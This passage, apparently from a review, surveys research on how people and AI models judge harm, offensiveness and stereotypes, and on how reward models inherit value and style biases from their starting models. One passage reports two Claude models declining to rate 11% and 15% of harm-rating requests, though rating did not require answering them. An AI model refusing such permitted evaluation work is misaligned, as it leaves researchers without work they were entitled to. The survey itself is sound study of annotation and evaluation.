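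Moral values predict safety labels better than demographic groups do, which fits the earlier finding that strictness varies more within a cultural zone than between zones. Saakyan and colleagues still recommend recruiting raters by country, because asking every rater about their values is costly and hard to do on a large scale.

Country and moral values partly overlap as explanations, since people acquire many of their moral concerns from the society they grow up in. The questionnaire also measured concerns and ratings in the same people without changing either, so it cannot show that the concerns cause the ratings. But country and moral values are only loosely linked, which matters when choosing annotators. An Indian rater who gives little weight to purity may be a poor guide to what offends most Indians, and a pool with the right number of people from each country can still be unrepresentative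 in its moral views.

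## Why individuals disagree about harmful requests, and whether models track it

Two people of the same age, sex and nationality can rate the same request very differently, and sorting raters into cultural quadrants leaves most of that disagreement unexplained. Studying this disagreement requires many ratings from each person, on requests that divide people within one country. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings from 100 people in the US, who each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot.

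### Writing requests that divide people

Most safety datasets consist largely of clear cases. To get borderline ones, Li and colleagues started from 5,692 requests in AIR-Bench 2024, an existing safety test, and worked in three steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote 11 versions of each request, from level 0.0 (harmless) to level 1.0 (plainly harmful). One of the examples it received was about locks. Level 0.0 asked how a pin tumbler lock works, level 0.5 asked about opening a basic lock with everyday items, and level 1.0 asked for a fast, quiet way to pick a house lock without leaving a trace. This step produced 62,612 requests.
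2. Two specialised models described each request. One listed the harmful actions and effects that might follow from an answer, in 16 and 7 types. The other listed the values, rights and duties at stake, which the researchers grouped into 39 categories.
3. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate sets and keeps the better ones, selected the final 150. It aimed to put 64% of them at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 1% at each extreme, while covering all types of harm and value evenly.

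Raters imagined that the chatbot gave a helpful and accurate answer, then rated the request's potential for harm from 0 to 100. The scale ran from a question about the weather in Seattle (0) to a question about how to traffic children across borders (100), and raters used their own values to place requests in between.

Average ratings correlated fairly well with the intended levels (0.59), and raters disagreed most about requests at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive requests asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Carelessness does not explain the disagreement, because the same raters gave clearly harmful control requests an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7.

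### What explained the ratings

Li and colleagues fitted a series of regression models to the 15,000 ratings.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the request | 27% |
| Rater traits | 2% |
| Rater traits and their interactions with each other | 7% |
| Request features, rater traits and interactions between the two | about 30% |

People rated requests higher when they involved direct, physical or criminal danger, such as harm to children or self-harm, than when the likely damage was psychological or social. The rater traits included age, education, politics and religion, along with questionnaire scores for moral foundations, Schwartz values and empathy. People who used social media often or had experienced abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

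The effect of one trait also depended on others. Political differences, for example, were larger among people with more experience of online abuse. Adding such interactions raised the share that traits explained from 2% to 7%.

These figures are low partly because raters' traits cannot explain why one request gets higher ratings than another. If 40% of the variance lies between requests, traits that explain 7% of the total variance explain about 11% of the disagreement over a given request.

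Even so, the figures for traits may be too high. With only 100 raters, 24 predictors unrelated to strictness would explain about 24% (24/99) of the variance in raters' averages by chance. If that variance were a fifth of the total, chance alone would explain almost 5% of the total. The researchers' method drops weak predictors, but their trait model treats one person's 150 ratings as though 150 people had given them, so it probably keeps too many predictors. The 27% for request features has a similar weakness because it rests on 42 features of only 150 requests, but it is too large for chance to explain most of it.

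These results are evidence against each demographic group having its own category of harm. If each group did, knowing someone's group would help much more in predicting their ratings. But the results don't show that everyone shares one category. Most of the disagreement is between people with the same measured traits. Some of it is probably inconsistency, since annotators often contradict their own earlier answers. Each person rated each request only once, so the study can't separate settled opinions from passing impressions.

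### Small averages and large gaps on particular items

Rater traits on their own, like cultural zones, capture only threshold differences. To find boundary differences, Li and colleagues tested whether traits changed how much weight people gave to particular features of a request. Many of these interactions were statistically significant, but all were tiny. For instance, religious people reacted slightly more strongly to sexual content. The largest interaction had a coefficient of 0.036 standard deviations, or about one point if the ratings have a standard deviation of 30.

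An average like this can hide a large gap on a few items. Suppose that two equally large groups give the same average ratings to 95 of every 100 requests, but one group rates the other five 40 points higher. The average gap across all requests is then 2 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 30, group membership alone explains about 0.1% of their variance, and even a statistical model that includes the group difference on those five requests explains only about 2%. A filter that used the average rating would still be 20 points away from both groups on those five.

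Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for effects of this kind in four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive posts, including D3CODE. Their multilevel model allows for each rater's strictness, so a few strict raters are less likely to make their whole group look strict. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater trait mattered on its own. An earlier analysis of one of those datasets, which did not allow for individual strictness, had found effects of gender and age.

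Raters' traits did matter when posts contained certain words. In one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In D3CODE, women appeared to give higher ratings than men to posts with slurs about prostitution. A developer could use such results to decide which posts need more raters from a particular group, instead of recruiting a larger mixed pool for every post.

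The individual findings are less certain than the general pattern. Maurer and colleagues searched up to 5,264 possible effects, and when they split D3CODE's raters into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

### Agreement on severity and disagreement on cases

People with experience of a harm can also disagree about it, as *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) shows. For this study, three Microsoft researchers worked with disabled people to define 12 categories of disability-related harm, such as dangerous advice, stereotyping, pity and erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters). They wrote 175 prompts to test for these harms. Some were hostile, and others were everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg.

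Four annotators with disabilities rated how harmful each prompt was, from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the 12 categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. The annotators may differ mainly in their thresholds for calling a prompt harmful, though the correlation compares category averages, which hide disagreements about single prompts. Such similar rankings are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability.

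The annotators agreed much less about the models' replies. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 each answered all 175 prompts, and two annotators judged whether each of the 525 replies was harmful. They disagreed on 27% of them, and kappa averaged 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18).

Prompts about erasure had some of the highest severity ratings, averaging 4.55 out of 5, yet pairs of annotators rarely agreed beyond chance about which replies were harmful. Different thresholds alone can produce a low kappa, but here the annotators seem to have agreed that erasure is serious while disagreeing about what counts as erasure. This reading is tentative because only 10 prompts and 30 replies concerned erasure. The annotation team also included all three authors, who had helped to define the categories and may have agreed on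 their ranking more than outsiders would.

Automated filters missed nearly all of these harms. When Kim and colleagues ran two filters on the replies, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the harmful ones and an academic hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. Every harmful reply that either filter flagged involved stereotyping. The gap arises because the filters look for abuse and have no category for harms like polite advice to touch a hot pan, not because their cut-offs are in the wrong place.

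### Reasons that the supplied categories left out

Ratings alone do not show why people judge something harmful. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from 637 people who had rated 1,000 AI-generated images, apparently the same pool that produced the DIVE dataset. The rating form offered stereotypes, sexual content and violence as the main reasons for harm. Raters could also comment in their own words, and did so for about 17% of their ratings.

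Many comments gave reasons that the form did not list. Raters mentioned fear 233 times and sadness 62 times, sometimes about images they had marked as not harmful. Some treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, where a developer would see only a fault in the image. Others judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. One rater wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

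Raters gave the same label for different reasons. One image, from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", received 28 votes for "violent" and four for "not harmful", but some of the raters who commented said the paint could be mistaken for blood. The votes do not record whether raters objected to violence or to the risk of a misunderstanding, so a model cannot learn this distinction from them.

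The researchers used GPT-4o to find moral language in the comments, and it detected some in 24% of them. Harm ratings tended to be higher when comments appealed to care, equality or purity. Raters also disagreed more about images that prompted comments about care or purity. These two concerns also partly explained regional differences in D3CODE. A third of the raters left no comments and 14% left more than 20 each, so the comments overrepresent the raters who commented most often.

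Raters also answered separate questions on the form about how harmful they found the image and how harmful others would find it. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

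Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The groups also differed less when they judged for others than when they judged for themselves. The gap between men and women fell from 0.21 to 0.08, and the range across ethnic groups fell from 0.39 to 0.20. A developer who asks only what other people would find harmful will therefore measure smaller group differences than one who asks people about themselves.

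Women's ratings remained higher than men's by almost the same amount after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. That fits a general difference in threshold better than a special sensitivity to images of one's own group.

### How well models predicted individual raters

A model could learn a person's category from that person's ratings, without knowing their background. To test this, Li and colleagues set aside 50 of the 150 requests and fit the models on the other 100, using either one person's ratings or the average of all the raters. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between a prediction and an individual's rating.

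The methods worked as follows:

- **No examples:** the model simply predicts a rating.
- **Examples:** the prompt includes requests with their ratings.
- **Value profile:** GPT-4.1 first turns the ratings into a list of the values that the rater seems to hold, then predicts from the list.
- **Feature weights:** SafetyAnalyst, a safety model that lists possible harms and benefits, adjusts how much each one counts.

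The table gives errors in points on the 100-point scale.

| Model | Method | Same prediction for everyone | Personalised | Requests rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 38.6 | | 100% |
| WildGuard 7B, safe or unsafe | no examples | 40.3 | | 100% |
| WildGuard 7B, probability | no examples | 36.4 | | 100% |
| SafetyAnalyst 8B | feature weights | 36.1 | 31.1 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | no examples | 26.3 | | 100% |
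| GPT-4.1 | value profile | 26.0 | 23.3 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | examples | 25.4 | 19.6 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | examples | 25.6 | 19.5 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | examples | 26.9 | 23.3 | 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | examples | 25.4 | 21.0 | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | examples | 25.5 | 22.3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | examples | 25.0 | 20.1 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | examples | 25.9 | 20.7 | 100% |
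| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | examples | 26.1 | 20.8 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | examples | 25.5 | 20.1 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | examples | 27.3 | 22.9 | 88.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | examples | 25.7 | 19.7 | 65.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | examples | 26.1 | 20.9 | 97.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | examples | 25.7 | 20.7 | 98.8% |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about a point either way, so the differences among the better models mean little. Qwen3 8B's good score covers only the two-thirds of requests that it rated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4 declined to rate 11% and 15% of the requests, although rating a request does not require answering it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

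WildGuard, a guard model, did worse than random guessing when its yes-or-no verdicts counted as 0 or 100. That scoring is harsh, because either number is far from a rating of 50, and a platform that only has to decide whether to block something may not need a finer scale. But WildGuard did little better than guessing even when scored on its probabilities, which can fall anywhere between those extremes.

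Personalisation helped every model that could use it. GPT-4.1's error fell by about a quarter, from 26.3 points with no examples to 19.6 with one person's ratings. Giving it the average ratings of all 100 people reduced the error by less than a point. Much of the error without personalisation may therefore come from disagreement among raters, since no single prediction can match them all. Li and colleagues do not report how well the human average would predict each rater, so it is unclear how close the models came to the best a single prediction could do.

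Some of the gain from personalisation may come from correcting for differences in threshold, since a hundred ratings show how strict a person is and whether they use the ends of the scale. The models also seem to have learned something about boundaries. When the prompt held only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, predictions improved if those ratings were of requests similar to the one being rated. Choosing similar requests made no consistent difference when the examples carried average ratings, so the benefit came from knowing how that person judged that kind of request.

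Value profiles, which are lists such as "values privacy" and "distrusts authority", gave less than half the improvement that examples did. Either such lists leave out much of what determines a person's ratings, or the model that writes them fails to find it.

### Describing the rater to the model

Few people will rate a hundred requests to help a chatbot, but a developer may know their age or country. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of information helps a model predict what a rater will find offensive. They used DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN; the last is a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness.

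The study treats a rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = general view of the text + shift for people with this background + individual remainder

Models received either the text alone, the text with a description of the rater, or the text, the description and an instruction to reason about how someone with that background might react. The table shows averages for nine models prompted without further training.

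| | Text only | With description | With description and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual raters: balanced accuracy | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Demographic groups: squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| All raters together: squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| All raters together: balanced accuracy | 67.3% | 68.0% | 69.0% |

The description made almost no difference for individuals, and it slightly worsened the predictions of four smaller models that the researchers trained for the task. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text in any of the datasets, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

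The errors fell for groups and for all raters together. The researchers' explanation is that averaging removes individual differences and leaves the small effect of background visible. If individual differences have a variance of 0.20, averaging 30 raters reduces it to 0.20/30, or about 0.007. An improvement of 0.01 in squared error would be hard to notice for one rater, but it would exceed the noise that remains for the group.

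Averaging may also make the rater descriptions look more useful than they are. A model that sees only the text will give much the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its average will be close to 0 or 1. Adding descriptions makes the answers vary, which moves the average towards the middle. Where people are divided, this lowers the squared error even if the model assigns the answers to the wrong raters. Balanced accuracy, which this affects less, rose by under two points.

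The models' direct estimates of general opinion suggest that describing a rater partly works by prompting models to allow for disagreement. For 37.1% of the texts, models given no description predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be offended. That share fell to 26.9% with a description and to 25.6% with both a description and reasoning. The true share was 16.8%. The estimates improved most for texts that divided people, although a description of one rater should have no bearing on what everyone thinks.

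Models could also predict a little about particular groups. They were better at identifying which groups tended to be more easily offended when they reasoned about a description of the rater's background than when they had no description. They were much worse at predicting how a group's reaction to a specific text would differ from its general tendency, and prompted models got the direction of that difference right less than four percentage points more often than chance. A developer could therefore use these descriptions to estimate how divided a population is, but not to decide what one user would find offensive.

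### Whether models sit closer to some groups

A model that receives no description may still resemble some raters more than others. *The Ghost Annotator*, the study in which models matched the largest group of raters least, measures this indirectly. It takes the items where a model chose a label that no human rater did. For these "ghost" labels, it calculates how far the model's predictions are from the human ones and summarises the distances in three numbers. It does the same for all of each human rater's labels, then finds the quarter of raters whose numbers are closest to the model's.

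If a model were equally close to every group, about 25% of each group would fall into that nearest quarter. The researchers tested four small Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They built the models' profiles on three datasets and compared them with D3CODE's raters, the only ones with balanced demographics. Of the ten groups, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest share in the nearest quarter, about 21 to 22%, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest, 28 to 29%.

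About 36 of the 169 men in the first group were in the nearest quarter, where 42 would be expected. Chance could easily produce a gap of about six people in a group of that size. The researchers stress instead that the figures were nearly identical for all four models. But the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if each rater is counted four times, presumably once per model. The four results would then share most of their data, and we could learn little about the models from their similarity.

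The pattern was also less stable when the researchers built the profiles on D3CODE itself. Young men from sub-Saharan Africa were then the furthest group for two of the four models, and young Latin American men and young Indian women were the furthest for the other two. Because the measure compares patterns of mismatch and not the labels themselves, it cannot show whether a model is stricter or more lenient than a group. The study does not establish that models are further from African raters than from others, but it is a reason to look for such a gap in larger models with a more direct measure.

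### Models' ratings of stereotypes

Comparing ratings by subject gives clearer results than comparing them by rater. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, analysed about 650,000 short stories that 23 models wrote in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as a low income. The researchers recorded the characteristics the models added and looked for pairs that occurred together at least twice as often as expected. All 23 models, for example, tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and ten tended to make wealthy characters Jewish.

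The researchers then asked 247 people in the UK whether each of 1,580 such associations reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5. About eight people rated each association. The same 23 models answered the same question, and their average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.62. The correlation must be below 1 partly because an average of about eight people's ratings is imprecise.

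Le Jeune and colleagues report, in a summary of the work, that models agreed with the panel an average of 77% of the time on the simpler question of whether an association was harmful or benign. Agreement ranged from 61% for GPT-5 Nano to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B. This measure favors lenient models because the panel judged only 118 of the 784 associations in the main analysis to be harmful. A model that called every association benign would agree with the panel on 85% of them.

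Models gave lower harm ratings than the panel to stereotypes about age, marital status, politics, education, employment, income, religion, immigration, and city or country life, by 0.13 to 0.31 points on average. They gave higher ratings to stereotypes about gender (by 0.12 points) and about whether a person is transgender (by 0.15). Google's models were more lenient overall, and most of OpenAI's were stricter. After the researchers adjusted for these differences in overall harshness, American, European and Chinese models showed a similar pattern across subjects.

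The difference in overall harshness is a threshold difference, but the pattern across subjects is a boundary difference, because models rate gender stereotypes as worse relative to class or age stereotypes than the panel does. Le Jeune and colleagues note that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training, which may have made models more sensitive to it. They did not compare models before and after such training, so the pattern could also come from training on general text.

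The pattern also depends on the panel. All the raters lived in the UK and 90% were White. The researchers chose a uniform panel to avoid averaging opposed cultural views, and they accept that other raters might produce a different list of subjects. British raters may be unusually alert to class stereotypes, and raters elsewhere might find the models' ratings of income and education about right.

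## Reward models trained on the same preferences but different base models

A model's judgments can differ from its annotators' because of how it learned from their choices, or because of what it learned earlier from general text. Le Jeune and colleagues could not tell which of these made models stricter about gender stereotypes than about class stereotypes. Reward models make the question easier to study, because researchers can train two different base models on the same choices and check whether their judgments still differ.

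### How a reward model learns from choices

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts with two replies each and record which reply an annotator prefers. They take an existing language model, replace its next-word output with a single number, and train it to give the preferred reply the higher number. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that someone would choose reply A over reply B:

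P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Researchers therefore usually compare reward models by how they rank the same answers.

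The formula also gives each reply one score for everybody. If 73% of annotators prefer A and 27% prefer B, the best-fitting scores differ by 1, whether the 27% are a group with consistent views of their own or just happened to choose differently that day.

Researchers often call whatever model they start from the "base model", even if its developer has already trained it to follow instructions. Several of the models below had such training, so "starting model" is the safer term.

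### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten leading open reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as the answer. Models built on Google's Gemma scored about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000.

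One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preferences, but built one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama model to variants of "freedom". Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" and "blacks". The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in replies that annotators rejected. A similar process may explain why one of the hate-speech classifiers that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained flagged every post containing "bisexual".

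Most of the same team then measured the difference more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computing time, they scored only words from two published dictionaries. One lists words for agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other lists words for the five moral foundations.

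When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. With bell-shaped distributions, a difference of that size means a random member of the higher group would score above a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

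The preference is relative, though the contrast between "freedom" and "love" tends to obscure this. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, and their communion words tended to rank higher. Both families therefore favored words about relationships over words about personal goals in their top answers, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly.

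When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, with Llama-based models ranking communion words higher and Gemma-based models ranking agency words higher. The reversal matters because reward models tend to overvalue common words, and a model that ranked "love" high only because the word is common would do so for both questions.

The results for moral foundations are less convincing on this point. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect which words a model tends to rank highly whatever the question.

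Comparing the ten finished models can show that the Gemma-based and Llama-based families differ, but not why, because the models also differ in size, training data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. In the 2025 results, the starting model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly reward models ranked tokens, but it explained little additional variation once the analysis included each model's position on RewardBench, the standard leaderboard for reward models.

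### Tracing the difference to the starting models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already appear in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues looked for it in log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. They gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same 54 prompts and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by how likely each model was to answer with them.

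The same pattern, including the reversal for the worst thing, appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions trained only on general text. Google's and Meta's later training therefore cannot be the only cause of the difference, although it may have strengthened or weakened it.

A second test used the mathematics of chatbot training. When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from where it started. In theory, the result is

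new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward score)

where β sets how strongly the scores count. Anyone who has the old and new probabilities can work backwards to the scores. The researchers treated Gemma as the "old" model and Llama as the "new" one, and asked what reward would turn the first into the second.

The raw answer is the difference between the log-probabilities, but it exaggerates words that neither model would ever use. Suppose that Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 40% and Llama gives it 10%. The difference in logarithms is −1.4. For a meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a quadrillion in Llama, it is −6.9, five times as large. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

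implicit score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

with p for Gemma and q for Llama. "Love" now scores −0.35 and the meaningless token practically zero. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten authority words such as "obedience", and the measure recovered all ten.

In the real comparison, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from the asterisks that put text in bold. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The researchers had not built agency or communion into the measure, so this is good evidence that the difference is among the larger ones between the two families, at least for that question.

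### Training on identical preferences

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and used the same data and training settings for both. They trained one pair on the Skywork collection of about 77,000 preferences, and other pairs on parts of a larger collection, Unified Feedback. *RightDiff* (2026), a method for training reward models, also uses the Skywork data.

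With Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stayed about the same to the end without closing. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

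| Preferences | Starting models | Gap in agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 to 53,000 (Unified Feedback) | Gemma and Llama | remains |
| About 77,000 (Skywork) | Gemma and Llama | narrower, but remains |
| 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Gemma and Llama | largely mitigated |
| 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Qwen compared with Gemma or Llama | remains |
| More than 630,000 (several sources) | Gemma and Llama, trained by another team | remains, and is large |

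The first three rows suggest that about 100,000 or more preferences are enough to reduce the difference. That threshold is approximate because the researchers measured the gap on a single question and each row is based on very few training runs. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Retraining every weight might have removed the starting model's influence sooner.

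The threshold does not hold for every base model. The reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma-based one did, and training on Skywork did not narrow the gap between it and the others; if anything, the gap widened.

The last row is harder to interpret. Its models were trained on 630,000 preferences, far more than any others in the table, but their developers also added a term to the training objective to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text. That term may have preserved the starting model's other tendencies too, so the result suggests a problem with this method more than a shortage of preferences.

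*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives partly independent support from chatbots. The researchers trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of feedback, using two training methods. They then asked the models to choose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five. They used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. The feedback shifted these weights, mostly in the first quarter of training, but the differences between Qwen and Llama remained.

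In the cake task, Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did and generally less to kindness, but in the one-word test, the Qwen-based reward model had the strongest preference for words like "love". The models were of different sizes and the tasks measure different things, so the results do not contradict each other. But they are a reason not to assume that a reward model that gives "love" a high score will produce a kinder chatbot. Christian and colleagues did not train any chatbots to test this.

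### What the gap implies about annotators

The Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models ranked the same words differently as answers to the same question. They cannot both match the ranking that the people behind the Skywork preferences would have given, whatever that ranking is, so at least one of the models has imperfect annotator fidelity on this question.

Nobody collected the annotators' own ranking, so it is unclear whether the Llama-based or the Gemma-based model is further from it. The two models moved towards each other during training, which is weak evidence that the recorded choices favour a ranking somewhere between theirs, because the Qwen-based model did not converge with them.

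The models' fidelity could be imperfect even if both learned their data well. Annotators compared complete replies, and few if any would have had to decide whether freedom is greater than love. Two reward models could predict the recorded choices equally well and still disagree about a question those choices do not settle. On such questions, a reward model presumably relies on associations it formed in general training.

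#### Partial comparisons with people

The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues included human judgments from a website called EloEverything. Visitors see two things with Wikipedia pages, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and say which they rank higher. The researchers collected 1.8 million of these comparisons and had the ten reward models score the same items.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two reward models. This means a model and the users agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs, while two models agreed on about 78%. The reward models' rankings were therefore closer to each other than to the users', whatever base model they started from. Of some 7,500 items, users ranked "Universe"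 first, while the models gave it an average rank of 320. Users ranked "Black people" around 200th, and the models ranked it around 6,600th.

These users are neither the annotators nor a sample of any country's population. They also saw pictures, and people who spend time ranking unrelated things may have unusual tastes. The comparison is evidence of a gap that reward models share, but it doesn't show whether Gemma's or Llama's influence moves a model further from its annotators' preferences.

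Surveys provide some evidence on how well reward models match the wider population. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score the possible answers to opinion questions, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with people's answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on one dataset, and the match depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group it was compared with. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, varied less between models. On questions from US surveys, the models tended to be closest to people from the South and people with less formal education.

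The range of match scores may partly be an artefact, because a reward model that rates every answer nearly equally produces nearly equal percentages, which look like a good match wherever opinion is divided. The seven models also differed in both starting model and training data, so the study cannot show which of the two made some of them match better.

#### How narrow the test is

All 54 prompts are variations on two questions, made by swapping "greatest" for "best" or "ever" for "of all time". Their agreement shows that the result holds when the questions are reworded, but not that it extends to other questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how to divide an inheritance. Christian and colleagues point out that searches for longer high-scoring answers gave similar results, but those answers were still short, often ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would produce.

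Reward models can be very sensitive to how a question is phrased. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested whether reward models score morally acceptable actions above unacceptable ones. On matched pairs of everyday scenarios, one model with 70 billion parameters chose correctly 39% of the time with a generic prompt and 99.6% of the time with a prompt that included an instruction. Judged by the first figure alone, the model would seem worse than chance at telling right from wrong. Differences in one-word answers could likewise shrink or grow in another format.

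### Differences in style

Testing reward models on one-word answers limits the influence of style. A reward model may score an ordinary reply higher because it is longer or neater, whatever values it expresses.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this effect for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to rewrite replies so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority view became the standard. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, and paid participants in the US and UK judged the other four features. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on Skywork preferences.

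The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The published agreement rates imply that an individual judge disagreed with the majority about 22% of the time, but this comparison favors the judges because each judge's vote counted toward the majority.

The conflict rate varied widely between features. Models and people conflicted on only about 15% of pairs for list formatting, because both usually preferred lists, but on over 50% for jargon. People chose the reply with more jargon 21% of the time and the models 48%. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, the two would have conflicted on 0.48 × 0.79 + 0.52 × 0.21, or about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices about jargon were therefore no better a guide to people's than unrelated choices.

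Part of the cause is the preference data. In a sample from Skywork, annotators chose the reply with jargon 54% of the time when only one of the two replies contained any. This slight preference may exist because better-informed replies happen to contain more technical terms. The reward models seem to have learned a general preference for jargon from it.

Conflicts over jargon or length don't show what a model treats as harmful or valuable, so counting them as differences in values would overestimate the distance between a model and its annotators. Length can also distort how a model's values are measured. If replies that defend individual freedom tend to be shorter, a reward model's lower scores for short replies could be mistaken for a dislike of freedom, or could hide a real preference for it. The dialect penalties that Mire and colleagues found raise the same difficulty, because a reply's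 wording changed its score while its meaning stayed the same.

The remedies also differ. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on about 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, in which the worse reply was always the one with the exaggerated feature. The average rate of conflict fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Reducing the gap between agency and communion took roughly 100,000 general preferences. The two figures are not directly comparable, because nobody has tried examples aimed specifically at agency and communion, and those might work just as quickly.

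Corrections for style can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. The oldest rewarded long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

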